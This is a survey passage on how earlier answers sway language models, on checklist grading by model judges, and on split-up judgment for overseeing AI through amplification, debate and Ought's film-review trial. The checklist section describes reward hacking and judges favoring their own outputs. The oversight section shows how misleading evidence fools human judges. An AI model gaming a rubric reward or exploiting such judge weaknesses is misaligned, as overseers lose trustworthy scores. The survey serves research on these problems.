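Early tokens can therefore influence later ones, but not the reverse. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, measured the effect of this by having small open models write the answer to a problem before the reasoning. Answering first lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a standard model, by up to 67% compared with reasoning first. It lowered the accuracy of LLaDA by at most 14%. LLaDA starts with a blank text and fills in the tokens it predicts with the most confidence, wherever they are, so it can fill in the reasoning before an answer that comes first on the page. On easy arithmetic it filled in the answer after about 10 of its 256 steps, but on the hardest problems it did so only after about 203.

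### Fixing the first answer

People who give different answers to a first question usually differ in other ways, so it is hard to tell how the first answer itself affected the next. With a language model, a researcher can insert either answer and keep everything else the same. Marcus Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, did this with 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

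Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Pairing the questions about each topic in both orders gave 3,600 ordered pairs. In the main version, Armstrong instructed the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Each pair was then run twice, with the model's answer to the first question filled in as yes in one run and no in the other. The two runs differed only in that one token, so any difference in the second answer came from the first answer.

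The shift for questions q₁ and q₂ is

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | first answer yes) − ℓ(q₂ | first answer no)

where ℓ is the log-odds of a yes, ln P(yes) − ln P(no). Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering yes to the second question after a yes and a 50% chance after a no. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0, so the shift is +1.39. A negative shift means that a first yes makes a second yes less likely.

A large shift in log-odds doesn't always change the answer. Raising the log-odds from 5 to 7 increases the probability of a yes only from 99.3% to 99.9%, while raising them from 0 to 2 increases it from 50% to 88%. The first answer changed the probability of a second yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

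Some of this influence may be justified. Someone who thinks most politicians are honest probably also thinks they are trustworthy, so the first answer gives the model information about the person it is supposed to imitate. The experiment measures the total influence of an earlier answer without separating out the justified part. Armstrong changed the first answer and not the order of the questions, so the experiment also differs from a test for order effects.

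### One direction for yes and no

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers. For each question, Armstrong took the list just after an inserted yes and subtracted the list just after an inserted no, which gave a direction from no to yes. The more closely two questions' directions aligned, the more positive the shift between their answers tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. Because each direction came from one question alone, Armstrong could predict how two questions would interact before asking them together.

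Averaging the arrows over many questions gives a single direction shared across topics. To test whether it mattered, Armstrong removed it in a range of layers with the rule

h ← h − ((h · u) − m)u

where h is the model's list of numbers, u is the shared direction, scaled to length 1, and m is the average position of ordinary text along it. The rule moves every text to the same position along the shared direction and leaves all other directions alone. At most 17% of the first answer's influence remained in any model. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow instructions, left between 75% and 106%.

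As a side effect, the removal made Gemma-2-27B about 15 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by 23 percentage points. Most of this damage came from changing the first token of the text, which many models use as a kind of anchor. When Armstrong left that token unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B.

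Even then, two Qwen3 models kept the same answer to only 60% and 66% of questions asked with no earlier question. The shared direction evidently also carries part of a model's general tendency to answer yes or no. Armstrong does not recommend using the method without testing it on the task at hand, and did not measure its effect on tasks where later answers should agree with earlier ones.

### When a yes makes the next yes less likely

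One might expect a model to be pulled toward repeating itself. But in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first yes made a second yes less likely for more than half the pairs. Three models in the study also had a base version, from before instruction tuning, and all three were more inclined to repeat themselves in that version:

| Model | Pairs where a yes made the next yes more likely, base version | After instruction tuning |
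|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 93% | 48% |

Some negative shifts make sense, since a person who calls a tomato a fruit may be less willing to call it a vegetable. But the questions' content can't fully explain the shifts. When a later release of Qwen3-4B played a survey respondent, a first yes made a second yes more likely for only 12% of pairs. When the instructions called it a helpful assistant, the figure rose to 81% for the same questions. Correcting for the influence of earlier answers would therefore require measuring it for each model and set of instructions, as pollsters have to for each pair of questions.

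### Survey tests on a model that is almost certain

Kang used the same later release, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, to test whether a language model satisfies the QQ equality, under which people are as likely to give different answers to two questions in one order as in the other. Kang tested 18 question pairs, ten of them from real surveys. For each pair, Kang recorded the model's probability of giving each answer to the first question, then inserted each answer into the conversation in turn and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the probability of a first answer by the probability of the second answer that follows it gives the probability of that combination. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions reversed.

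For 13 of the 18 question pairs, the probability that the two questions received different answers changed by more than two percentage points when their order was reversed. In a study of people, this would be evidence against the simplest quantum model of judgment. It is hard to interpret here because, for 17 of the 18 pairs, the language model gave one answer a probability above 99% in more than half of the measurements.

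Suppose a model is certain to answer yes and yes in one order, and yes and no in the other. The chance of two different answers is then 0% in one order and 100% in the other, so one changed answer produces the largest possible violation. If no answer changes, the equality holds. In a poll, a figure of 60% reflects a population in which some people say yes and others say no. A model whose probabilities are always near 0% or 100% has no such spread, so we learn little from the test beyond which answers the model gave.

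Those answers also depended on arbitrary labels. Each survey question had two options, labeled A and B, and Kang ran each pair of questions with the labels both ways round. For one pair from a 1997 survey, the difference between the orders was −56 percentage points with one labeling and +92 with the other, so the average of +18 was far from both. Instructions to answer as a survey respondent from the year of the original poll still produced nearly certain answers for seven of the eight pairs tested that way, but they did change whether pairs satisfied the equality. A pair from 1979 went from satisfying it to violating it almost completely.

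Kang recommends checking for this kind of certainty, and swapping the labels, before drawing conclusions about how a model reasons. Armstrong's log-odds can still detect an influence when a model is nearly certain, but that influence may never change an answer. Kang also tested only one model, which was unusual in Armstrong's study because it had the smallest share of positive shifts among the 22 models.

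### Tasks revealed a piece at a time

Armstrong and Kang studied one-word answers from open models, but the evidence on leading commercial models comes mainly from longer tasks in which the user supplies the details over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task. One example is a school math problem about the profit on a house. In the split version, the user first asks what profit a friend made, then gives the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value in separate messages. Another language model played the user and chose which detail to reveal next.

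These experiments split the information and not the question, but they compare a whole judgment with one that the model forms in stages, using the same facts by the end. As a control, the researchers also put all the separate details into one message as a list. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models they tested, got these scores out of 100:

| Task | Original instruction | Details listed in one message | Details over several messages |
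|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Math | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all the models and tasks, spreading the details over several messages cut scores by 39% on average. Listing them in one message cut scores by only about 5%, so rewording the task explains little of the loss. The scoring even favored the split version, because a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt.

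The models' consistency declined more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by about 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to around 50 points. The gap was still about 30 points when the models were set to always choose the most probable token, which removes most of the randomness. Small early differences apparently grew as the model built on them. In a separate test of two models, splitting a task into just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

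### Why the models lose their way

Laban and colleagues identify four causes in the records of these conversations:

- Models answer too early. On code and math, they averaged 31 points when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64 when it came in the last fifth.
- They build on their earlier attempts instead of starting again. Even the correct programs were 27% longer after a split conversation than after a single instruction.
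- They neglect the middle. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of the citations were to the last batch and 13% to the first, but only 8% each to the second and third.
- They write long replies, which tend to contain assumptions that the user never stated.

The comparison of early and late answers doesn't prove that waiting helps, because the models chose when to answer, and the problems they answered early may have differed from the others. A stronger test changes the earlier replies and keeps the user's messages the same. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, did this in 2,973 completed conversations by replacing every reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and having the model write its last reply again.

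The average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7, but scores on some tasks changed much more. Scores for commands to other software rose by 22 points, while those for code fell by 13. On the four tasks with a right or wrong result, blanking the replies turned 51% of the failed conversations into successes and 15% of the successful ones into failures. A model's earlier replies can contain useful work, such as a nearly finished function, as well as mistakes. In a smaller comparison, replacing the replies with filler of the same length had almost the same effect as replacing them with the single word, so the improvement didn't come simply from shortening the text.

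Li and colleagues also blanked one reply at a time in 237 conversations where splitting the task had lowered the score. In 64% of them, blanking at least one of the replies improved the result. This figure probably overstates the influence of single replies, because the researchers had picked conversations that went badly and gave each one several chances to improve. When they repeated 60 of the most influential changes, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

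### Newer models on the same test

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the original experiment on current models and found that the average loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. On Python code, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

Li and colleagues ran their own version, in which only the final answer counted. The losses, in points out of 100, were:

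| Model | Average loss from splitting the task |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-4o is the only one of these models that Laban and colleagues also tested, and its average fell by 28 points in their experiment. The two versions of the test are therefore not interchangeable, and the difference between that figure and GPT-5.6 Luna's 13.7-point loss can't all be credited to progress. Comparing the two models within the newer test is fairer, and there Luna's loss is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. Grok 4.5 had the highest score when it got the whole task at once but not the smallest loss, so a high score on the complete task doesn't guarantee a small loss when the details arrive in pieces.

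In the original experiment, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, lost about as much accuracy as other models. Training aimed directly at the problem may help more than longer reasoning. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes retraining five open models to answer as well in a split conversation as they do when they get everything at once. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, but the models had 3 to 14 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

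### Shortlisting before choosing

Order can also matter within a single question, when a model chooses from a list. In *Consider, Then Choose*, Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick an option without first writing any reasoning. Software agents use such models for quick decisions, such as which button to click. The page layout often determines the order of the options, so whoever controls the layout can influence the choice.

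Shuffling the options changed more answers when there were more options. When Qwen3-8B sorted bank customers' questions by topic, shuffling the topics changed 4.7% of its answers with two topics and 17.0% with twenty. On a harder set of exam questions with ten options, shuffling changed 44.4% of its answers. GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model, changed 27.7% of its answers on the same exam.

A common remedy is to show the list in every rotation, so that each option appears once in each position, and average the results. For options A, B and C, the rotations are ABC, BCA and CAB. This reduces the effect of order but doesn't remove it, because rotating ACB produces three different lists. Averaging over every order would remove the effect, but ten options have 3,628,800 orders.

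Huang and colleagues propose a two-stage method called Runoff. The model first considers each option alone and judges whether it is the right answer. Runoff then shortlists options from the highest score down until they hold at least 99% of the total probability, with a minimum of three. It ranks this shortlist by score, shows the model every rotation of the ranking, and averages the results. Neither stage uses the original order, so it can't affect the outcome. Runoff also reduces how much the model has to read when the list is long. With twenty options and a shortlist of four, the model reads 20 + 4² = 36 entries, compared with 20² = 400 for rotating the full list.

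The share of answers that changed after a shuffle, averaged over five sets of questions, was:

| Model | Single list | All rotations | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 11.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.4% | 7.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% |

The last three are commercial models. Mercury Decide and Jev 1.13 still changed some answers because they can respond differently to identical requests.

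Removing the order effect did not make the answers much more accurate. GPT-6 Luna was right 75.4% of the time with a single list, 77.0% with Runoff and 77.2% with all rotations. Gemma 4 12B did slightly worse with Runoff (72.2%) than with a single list (73.0%).

Runoff's weakness is that an option eliminated in the first stage can't return. For Qwen3-8B, the shortlist contained the right answer 90% of the time. The shortlist most often omits the right answer on questions that require reasoning, where a wrong option can look plausible until the right one appears beside it. On the exam questions, Runoff scored 57.0% with Gemma 4 12B, compared with 60.1% for rotating the full list. Keeping at least five options instead of three raised Qwen3-8B's exam score from 51.6% to 52.7%, but lowered its score on sorting newsgroup posts from 68.3% to 66.3%.

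One reason to eliminate weak options early, though, is that options a model has almost ruled out can still affect its choice among the others. When Huang and colleagues shuffled only the options outside Qwen3-8B's top three, 15.3% of its answers changed, nearly as many as the 17.8% that changed when they shuffled all the options.

### Answering in separate contexts

An earlier answer influences later ones because it stays in the text the model reads, so an obvious remedy is to ask each sub-question in a separate context, where the model can't see the other answers. An early test of this was *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), by Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. A model broke a question into sub-questions, answered each in its own context, and then used the answers to reach a conclusion.

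They mainly wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. To check, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and looked at whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably reached its answer some other way. By this standard, using separate contexts made the reasoning much more faithful than ordinary step-by-step reasoning in one text, but lost some of the accuracy that step-by-step reasoning had gained. The experiment predates models trained to reason at length before they answer.

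Later work has clarified when separation helps. MAKER, the puzzle-solving system, could use a separate call for every move because each call contained everything needed to choose the next one. Runoff's first stage also judges options separately, but on the two open models that stage alone was right only 63.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 69.0% once the model had compared the shortlisted options. Similarly, in the blanked conversations, keeping the replies hurt performance on one task but was necessary on another. A designer therefore has to decide what information each step needs, and leaving something out can do more harm than the order effect it prevents.

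Laban and colleagues tried adding a last message that restated every detail, while leaving the model's earlier attempts in the conversation. Scores improved but remained below those for a single complete message. They recommend that chatbot users ask the model to collect all the requirements into one instruction, then use that instruction to start a new conversation. This keeps the details without the failed attempts.

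Copies of the same model can make the same mistakes even when they answer in separate contexts. If a model then reads all the sub-answers together to reach a conclusion, their order can matter again. Combining the sub-answers with a fixed rule instead avoids this problem.

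## Grading by checklist: when a score is built from yes/no questions

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of another, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grader's prompt contains the task, the answer and instructions for marking it. The grader might rate a news summary from 1 to 5, or choose the better of two summaries. Either way, it judges the summary as a whole, which makes the result hard to act on. For example, a developer can't tell from a 4 what would have earned a 5. Many developers therefore replace the single score with a checklist of yes/no questions and count the yeses.

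### How BinEval builds a score

Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Judge*, describe a system of this kind called BinEval. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a reader's account of the paper, sets out the steps:

1. A model reads the instructions for the task and lists the requirements they contain.
2. It turns each requirement into yes/no questions and groups the questions under broader criteria, such as coherence or fluency.
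3. A grader model answers each question independently.
4. The score for a criterion is the share of its questions that got a yes. The overall score is the share of yeses among all the questions.

A summary with seven yeses out of ten scores 0.7, which becomes 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. If each question goes to the grader in a separate context, the order of the questions can't affect the score.

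On a standard set of news summaries, BinEval's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.563 with human ratings, the highest of the methods compared. But that version used a Claude model, while its main rival, G-Eval, used GPT-4 to give a single score after reasoning step by step. The difference in models could explain part of the gap, although BinEval also did well with a weaker model.

G-Eval was better at judging relevance. NotesByLex suggests that relevance can't be neatly divided into independent checks, whereas factual consistency can, because a grader can look for several distinct kinds of error.

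### A criterion with more questions counts for more

BinEval's overall score contains weights that nobody chose. If criterion d has n_d of the N questions and a score of S_d, the overall score is

S = Σ (n_d ÷ N) × S_d

A criterion's weight is therefore its share of the questions. Suppose summary A is accurate but clumsy, and summary B reads well but gets facts wrong. The checklist has four questions on accuracy and two on readability. A developer then replaces each readability question with four narrower ones. For example, "Is it easy to follow?" becomes questions about sentence length, jargon, pronouns and the order of events. Assume each narrower question gets the same answer as the one it replaces.

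| | Accuracy | Readability | Overall, 4 accuracy and 2 readability questions | Overall, 4 accuracy and 8 readability questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 100% | 50% | 5/6 = 83% | 8/12 = 67% |
| Summary B | 50% | 100% | 4/6 = 67% | 10/12 = 83% |

The summaries swap places because accuracy's weight has fallen from two-thirds to one-third, even though neither summary's score on either criterion has changed. This is a partition effect, much like when people give an event a higher probability because a form splits it into more parts. The fixed checklists that Mandler and colleagues studied don't have this problem, because they rank options by the first question on which the options differ, not by the number of yeses.

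A developer can avoid the hidden weights by scoring each criterion separately and then choosing the weights openly. With equal weights, both summaries get 75%, so in this example which one ranks higher depends only on the weights. Removing duplicate questions also helps. *Prosa* (2026) describes a method, RRD, that splits broad criteria into finer ones and then removes those that overlap or conflict. But a criterion with eight distinct questions would still count for more than one with two.

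### Agreement with human graders

Checklists have had mixed results in controlled comparisons. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight grader models with checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six different ways. The graders answered the checklist questions and then gave their own verdict, so no fixed rule combined the answers.

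When graders picked the better of two answers, six of the eight did worst without a checklist. The researchers also tried using a checklist only where a grader's repeated verdicts had disagreed. This made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of grader and checklist type when graders compared two answers, but in none when they rated a single answer from 1 to 5.

Furuhashi and colleagues then removed questions one at a time, using one small grader. In checklists that had lowered agreement with people, removing a question raised agreement about 40% of the time, though usually only slightly. More than 85% of the harmful questions they sampled looked reasonable. The human ratings may be partly at fault, because the experts who rated single answers agreed only loosely with one another.

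Checklists did worse in several other tests:

- *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compares checking an answer claim by claim against a reference with giving one verdict on the whole answer. With matched prompts, the whole verdict was more accurate for all four graders on two datasets, by 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points on one and 1.75 to 7 on the other. On a third dataset, checking claim by claim was at least as accurate for every grader.
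- In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026), splitting the instructions for judging how well answers followed instructions cut GPT-4o's correlation with human preferences from 0.536 to 0.167.
- *SESSE* (2026) has a grader compare two answers on many sub-questions. Capable graders did about as well this way as with a whole judgment overall, but worse on reasoning and code. Narrow questions can't establish whether a program runs or a derivation holds from start to finish. The method also needed about 282 calls to a model per example.

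The combination rule may explain the fall to 0.167 more than the questions do. Under this rule, Pareto dominance, one answer beats another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A single mistaken mark can therefore cancel a preference that every other mark supports.

The type of task doesn't reliably predict which method will do better, either. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that detailed criteria help on reasoning tasks but hurt on coding tasks when some criteria are irrelevant. In SESSE, detailed criteria didn't help on reasoning tasks.

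### Consistency between graders

Checklists have a stronger case as a way to make scores repeatable. *CheckEval* (2024) reports that yes/no checklists raised the average agreement between grader models by 0.45 and made scores less variable. But presenting the criteria as a list doesn't seem to be enough. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), doing so slightly lowered agreement between graders (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), from 0.577 to 0.556 on news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on medical chats.

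The same experiment tested a fuller procedure for clarifying the criteria. Where the procedure raised the graders' agreement with each other, it had no detectable effect on their agreement with human experts.

### Asking together, separately or in another order

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three commercial models the same grading criteria either one at a time or all in one request. Each model marked nine sets of material that people had already graded. In 16 of the 27 comparisons, the two methods' accuracy was within five percentage points of each other, and in seven the result was inconclusive.

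The other four comparisons showed clear differences, two in each direction. Asking all the questions together raised accuracy on learners' essays by 5.9 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 6.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Asking them separately was better by 5.3 points for Luna on long answers to questions and by 4.5 for Gemini on chatbot replies. The essay results are the most secure because they remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

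Criteria are usually asked about separately to prevent a halo effect, but these results suggest that the benefit is small or absent for many tasks. Separate questions took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, partly because the models write a verdict and an explanation for every criterion with either method. Neither method removed the mistakes that graders shared. On all seven sets that used graded levels, the graders agreed with one another more than with the human marks.

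When a model grades several criteria in one request, their order can affect the scores, as one might expect if its earlier answers carry over into later ones. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open models score stories on six criteria and news summaries on four, each from 1 to 5. For 58 of the 60 combinations of model and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list. The average gap between the best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points across the tests, and the largest gap was 0.80.

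Averaging over different orders significantly improved the match with human ratings in six of twelve tests, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Averaging over balanced orders of the possible scores, instead of always listing them from 1 to 5, also changed which of four answers scored highest for 15 to 41% of prompts. The bias from score order persisted with only two levels and was weakest with three or five for most of the models.

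### Checklists as training rewards

A checklist score can also shape how a model behaves. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues extended the method to other subjects by using checklist results as the reward.

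Training on a checklist score is risky because it rewards only what is on the list. Suppose a medical checklist covers whether an answer names likely causes, recommends seeing a doctor and describes signs of an emergency, but not whether everything in it is true. An answer that does all three but includes a made-up drug dose scores 3 out of 3, while an entirely true answer that omits only the emergency signs scores 2. Training would then favor the answer with the made-up dose.

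The same omission may do little harm when the checklist is only used to compare existing answers, because careful writers tend to do well on both listed and unlisted qualities. Training a model on the checklist score can break that link, because the model isn't rewarded for unlisted qualities and may lose those that compete with listed ones, as brevity does with thoroughness.

A total can also hide how an essay did on a quality that is on the checklist. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), essays by language models scored 18.35 points higher than Korean students' essays, and two formal criteria accounted for 44.7% of the gap. Readers agreed closely on the totals (0.821 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less on creativity (0.405) or natural phrasing (0.231). A high total, even one that readers agreed on, was therefore weak evidence of creative writing.

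Some checklists include negative items, which deduct points for faults. HealthBench, a large test of medical chatbots, has them and gives each item an explicit weight. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that graders were especially prone to overrate their own answers on negative items.

This favoritism appeared even when every item had an objective answer. On programming problems, the items were tests the code had to pass. GPT-5 judged 97% of items correctly, but it wrongly passed its own failures at about 20 times the rate for unrelated models' failures. In another test, on following instructions such as "no commas", grading by checklist produced about as much favoritism as giving a single overall score and much less than choosing directly between two answers. Asking about one item at a time produced slightly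 more favoritism than asking about all of them together. A majority vote among graders from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

Pombal and colleagues expect such favoritism to speed up reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better. They did not run a training experiment, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Right as a whole, wrong in the parts

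Counting yeses treats success on the parts as a guide to the quality of the whole. An older experiment, which tested question answering rather than checklist grading, shows how the two can differ. In *Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo broke 91 hard science and mathematics questions into 359 intermediate questions and 1,121 basic ones. Eight models answered all of them, and GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer from 1 to 5.

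Models usually did better on the basic questions than on the hard ones, but the reverse also occurred. With Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, answers to deeper questions scored below the average for their component questions in 41% of the cases examined, and the gap in those cases was about 0.9 points. The opposite gap, in which a component answer scored below the deeper answers that relied on it, was less common (23%) but larger, at about 1.3 points.

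In one example, both the weakest and the strongest open models explained well why a type of fraction is important for describing mathematical tangles, but neither could correctly describe how to construct a tangle from a given number. In another, the strongest model, Llama 3 70B, recalled a complicated formula but couldn't apply it. Ko and colleagues suggest that models can memorize a general explanation more easily than a calculation whose numbers change each time.

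Some of the measured gaps may be noise. The measure counts any shortfall as a gap and sets the rest to zero, so random scoring errors would create gaps in both directions. The overall gaps were also much smaller in the strongest model than in the weakest, and all eight models are now old.

The tangle example shows why it can be hard to choose between a whole score and a checklist. A grader who reads only the explanation would give it a high mark, while one who asks for the construction would fail it. The high mark may be fair if the purpose is to explain why the fractions matter, but the failed component is the better guide for someone who needs to construct a tangle.

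## Trials of split-up judgment for supervising AI

A developer who grades news summaries by checklist can read a few of them and check whether the scores make sense. Scalable oversight deals with work that the supervisor can't check this way, such as a long research project in a field she doesn't know. Several proposals for it assume that people can reach a hard judgment by combining smaller ones they can make. The proposals differ in who chooses the smaller judgments, which matters because whoever divides a question can influence the answer.

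### Who chooses the sub-questions

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a human supervisor chooses the simpler questions. Suppose she has to compare two designs for a city's transit system. She asks copies of an AI model which design would serve riders better, what each would cost and what could go wrong, and then weighs the answers herself. Developers train the model to produce the resulting answer in one step. She then uses the improved model on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

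The person answering the question asks her sub-questions one at a time and can choose each one after seeing the previous answer, so the path she takes may affect her conclusion. The model learns only from the original question and her conclusion, and may solve such problems in a completely different way from her.

The training method that Christiano and colleagues tested depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of a model can do better than one copy alone. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because any improvement gives the model something to learn from. They tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated many times. To find the result of 20 shuffles, it could find the result of 10 and then apply 10 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did with ordinary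 training on the right answers. But a program chose every sub-question, and each split was exact, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems.

Ought, a research nonprofit, studied a broader idea called factored cognition, or dividing intellectual work into small, mostly independent tasks. *AGISF Week 4* describes a version in which each worker has 15 minutes and can pass sub-questions to other workers, who can do the same. Each worker chooses how to divide their piece, and nobody has to understand the whole problem.

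In debate, the AI systems under supervision choose the sub-questions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. In the recursive form, one model divides its claim into subclaims and its opponent picks one to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a point that the judge can settle.

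*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a computer program. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to which version of a software library the company uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the program. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses a related form called debate with cross-examination. The opponent accepts each step of a computation until it challenges one, and the judge rules only on that step.

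### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Factored evaluation applies this approach to checking arguments. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, an expert read the review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% confident was true or at least 90% confident was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut each step.

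The judges had not read the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if the subclaims were true. The main analysis covers 49 of these arguments, or claim trees (24 for true claims and 25 for false ones). It uses 2,722 judgments, including judgments of the claims alone and of shorter arguments that went straight from quotations to the claim.

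The combination rule was that every step had to pass. To decide whether a step passed, Ought put its judgments in order from lowest to highest, took the one at a chosen percentile, and compared it with a chosen threshold. The results with the best settings for each kind of argument were:

| | Bare claim | Claim and quotations | Claim, subclaims and quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
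| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that were true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy (share of all claims classified correctly) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Judges who saw the full arguments did better, with an accuracy of 69%, but still rejected more than half of the true claims.

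Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. Such fitting makes any method look better. Even for the bare claims, where the judges had no other information, it produced an accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for rejecting every claim. For the full arguments, the best settings were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With about seven judgments per step, the 1st percentile is close to the lowest judgment, so a single very doubtful judge could usually cause an argument to be rejected.

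Other settings gave worse results for the same arguments:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The results vary so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. The experiment did not show that subclaims helped, since the difference between the two kinds of argument was small and some judges of the longer arguments had more text to read.

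### When a quotation misleads

One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which a reader could easily take to mean teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, as the rest of the review made clear. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the whole review, Ought describes such cases as

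P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who believed the claim could therefore be reasoning well from the evidence on the screen. Adding more judges wouldn't help, because they would all read the same misleading words. The second expert couldn't easily correct the impression, because they could quote only 200 characters in a rebuttal, and the clues were scattered through a review that could be as long as 5,000 characters.

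Judges also overlooked missing evidence. One argument said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased about its artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The rebuttal could only quote the review, and no quotation could point out that something was absent. Ought found that overlooked gaps contributed to eight of the nine wrongly accepted claims it examined at the 25th-percentile setting. (The precision and recall for that setting imply eight wrong acceptances, not nine.)

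At the same setting, judges rejected 12 true claims. In six of these cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, one review described a heroine's miserable encounters in a way that made clear the critic admired the film, but no single sentence said so. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, so better arguments might have prevented some of them.

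Ought's employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited short arguments, so the results may not apply to claims that other people choose.

### Summaries of summaries

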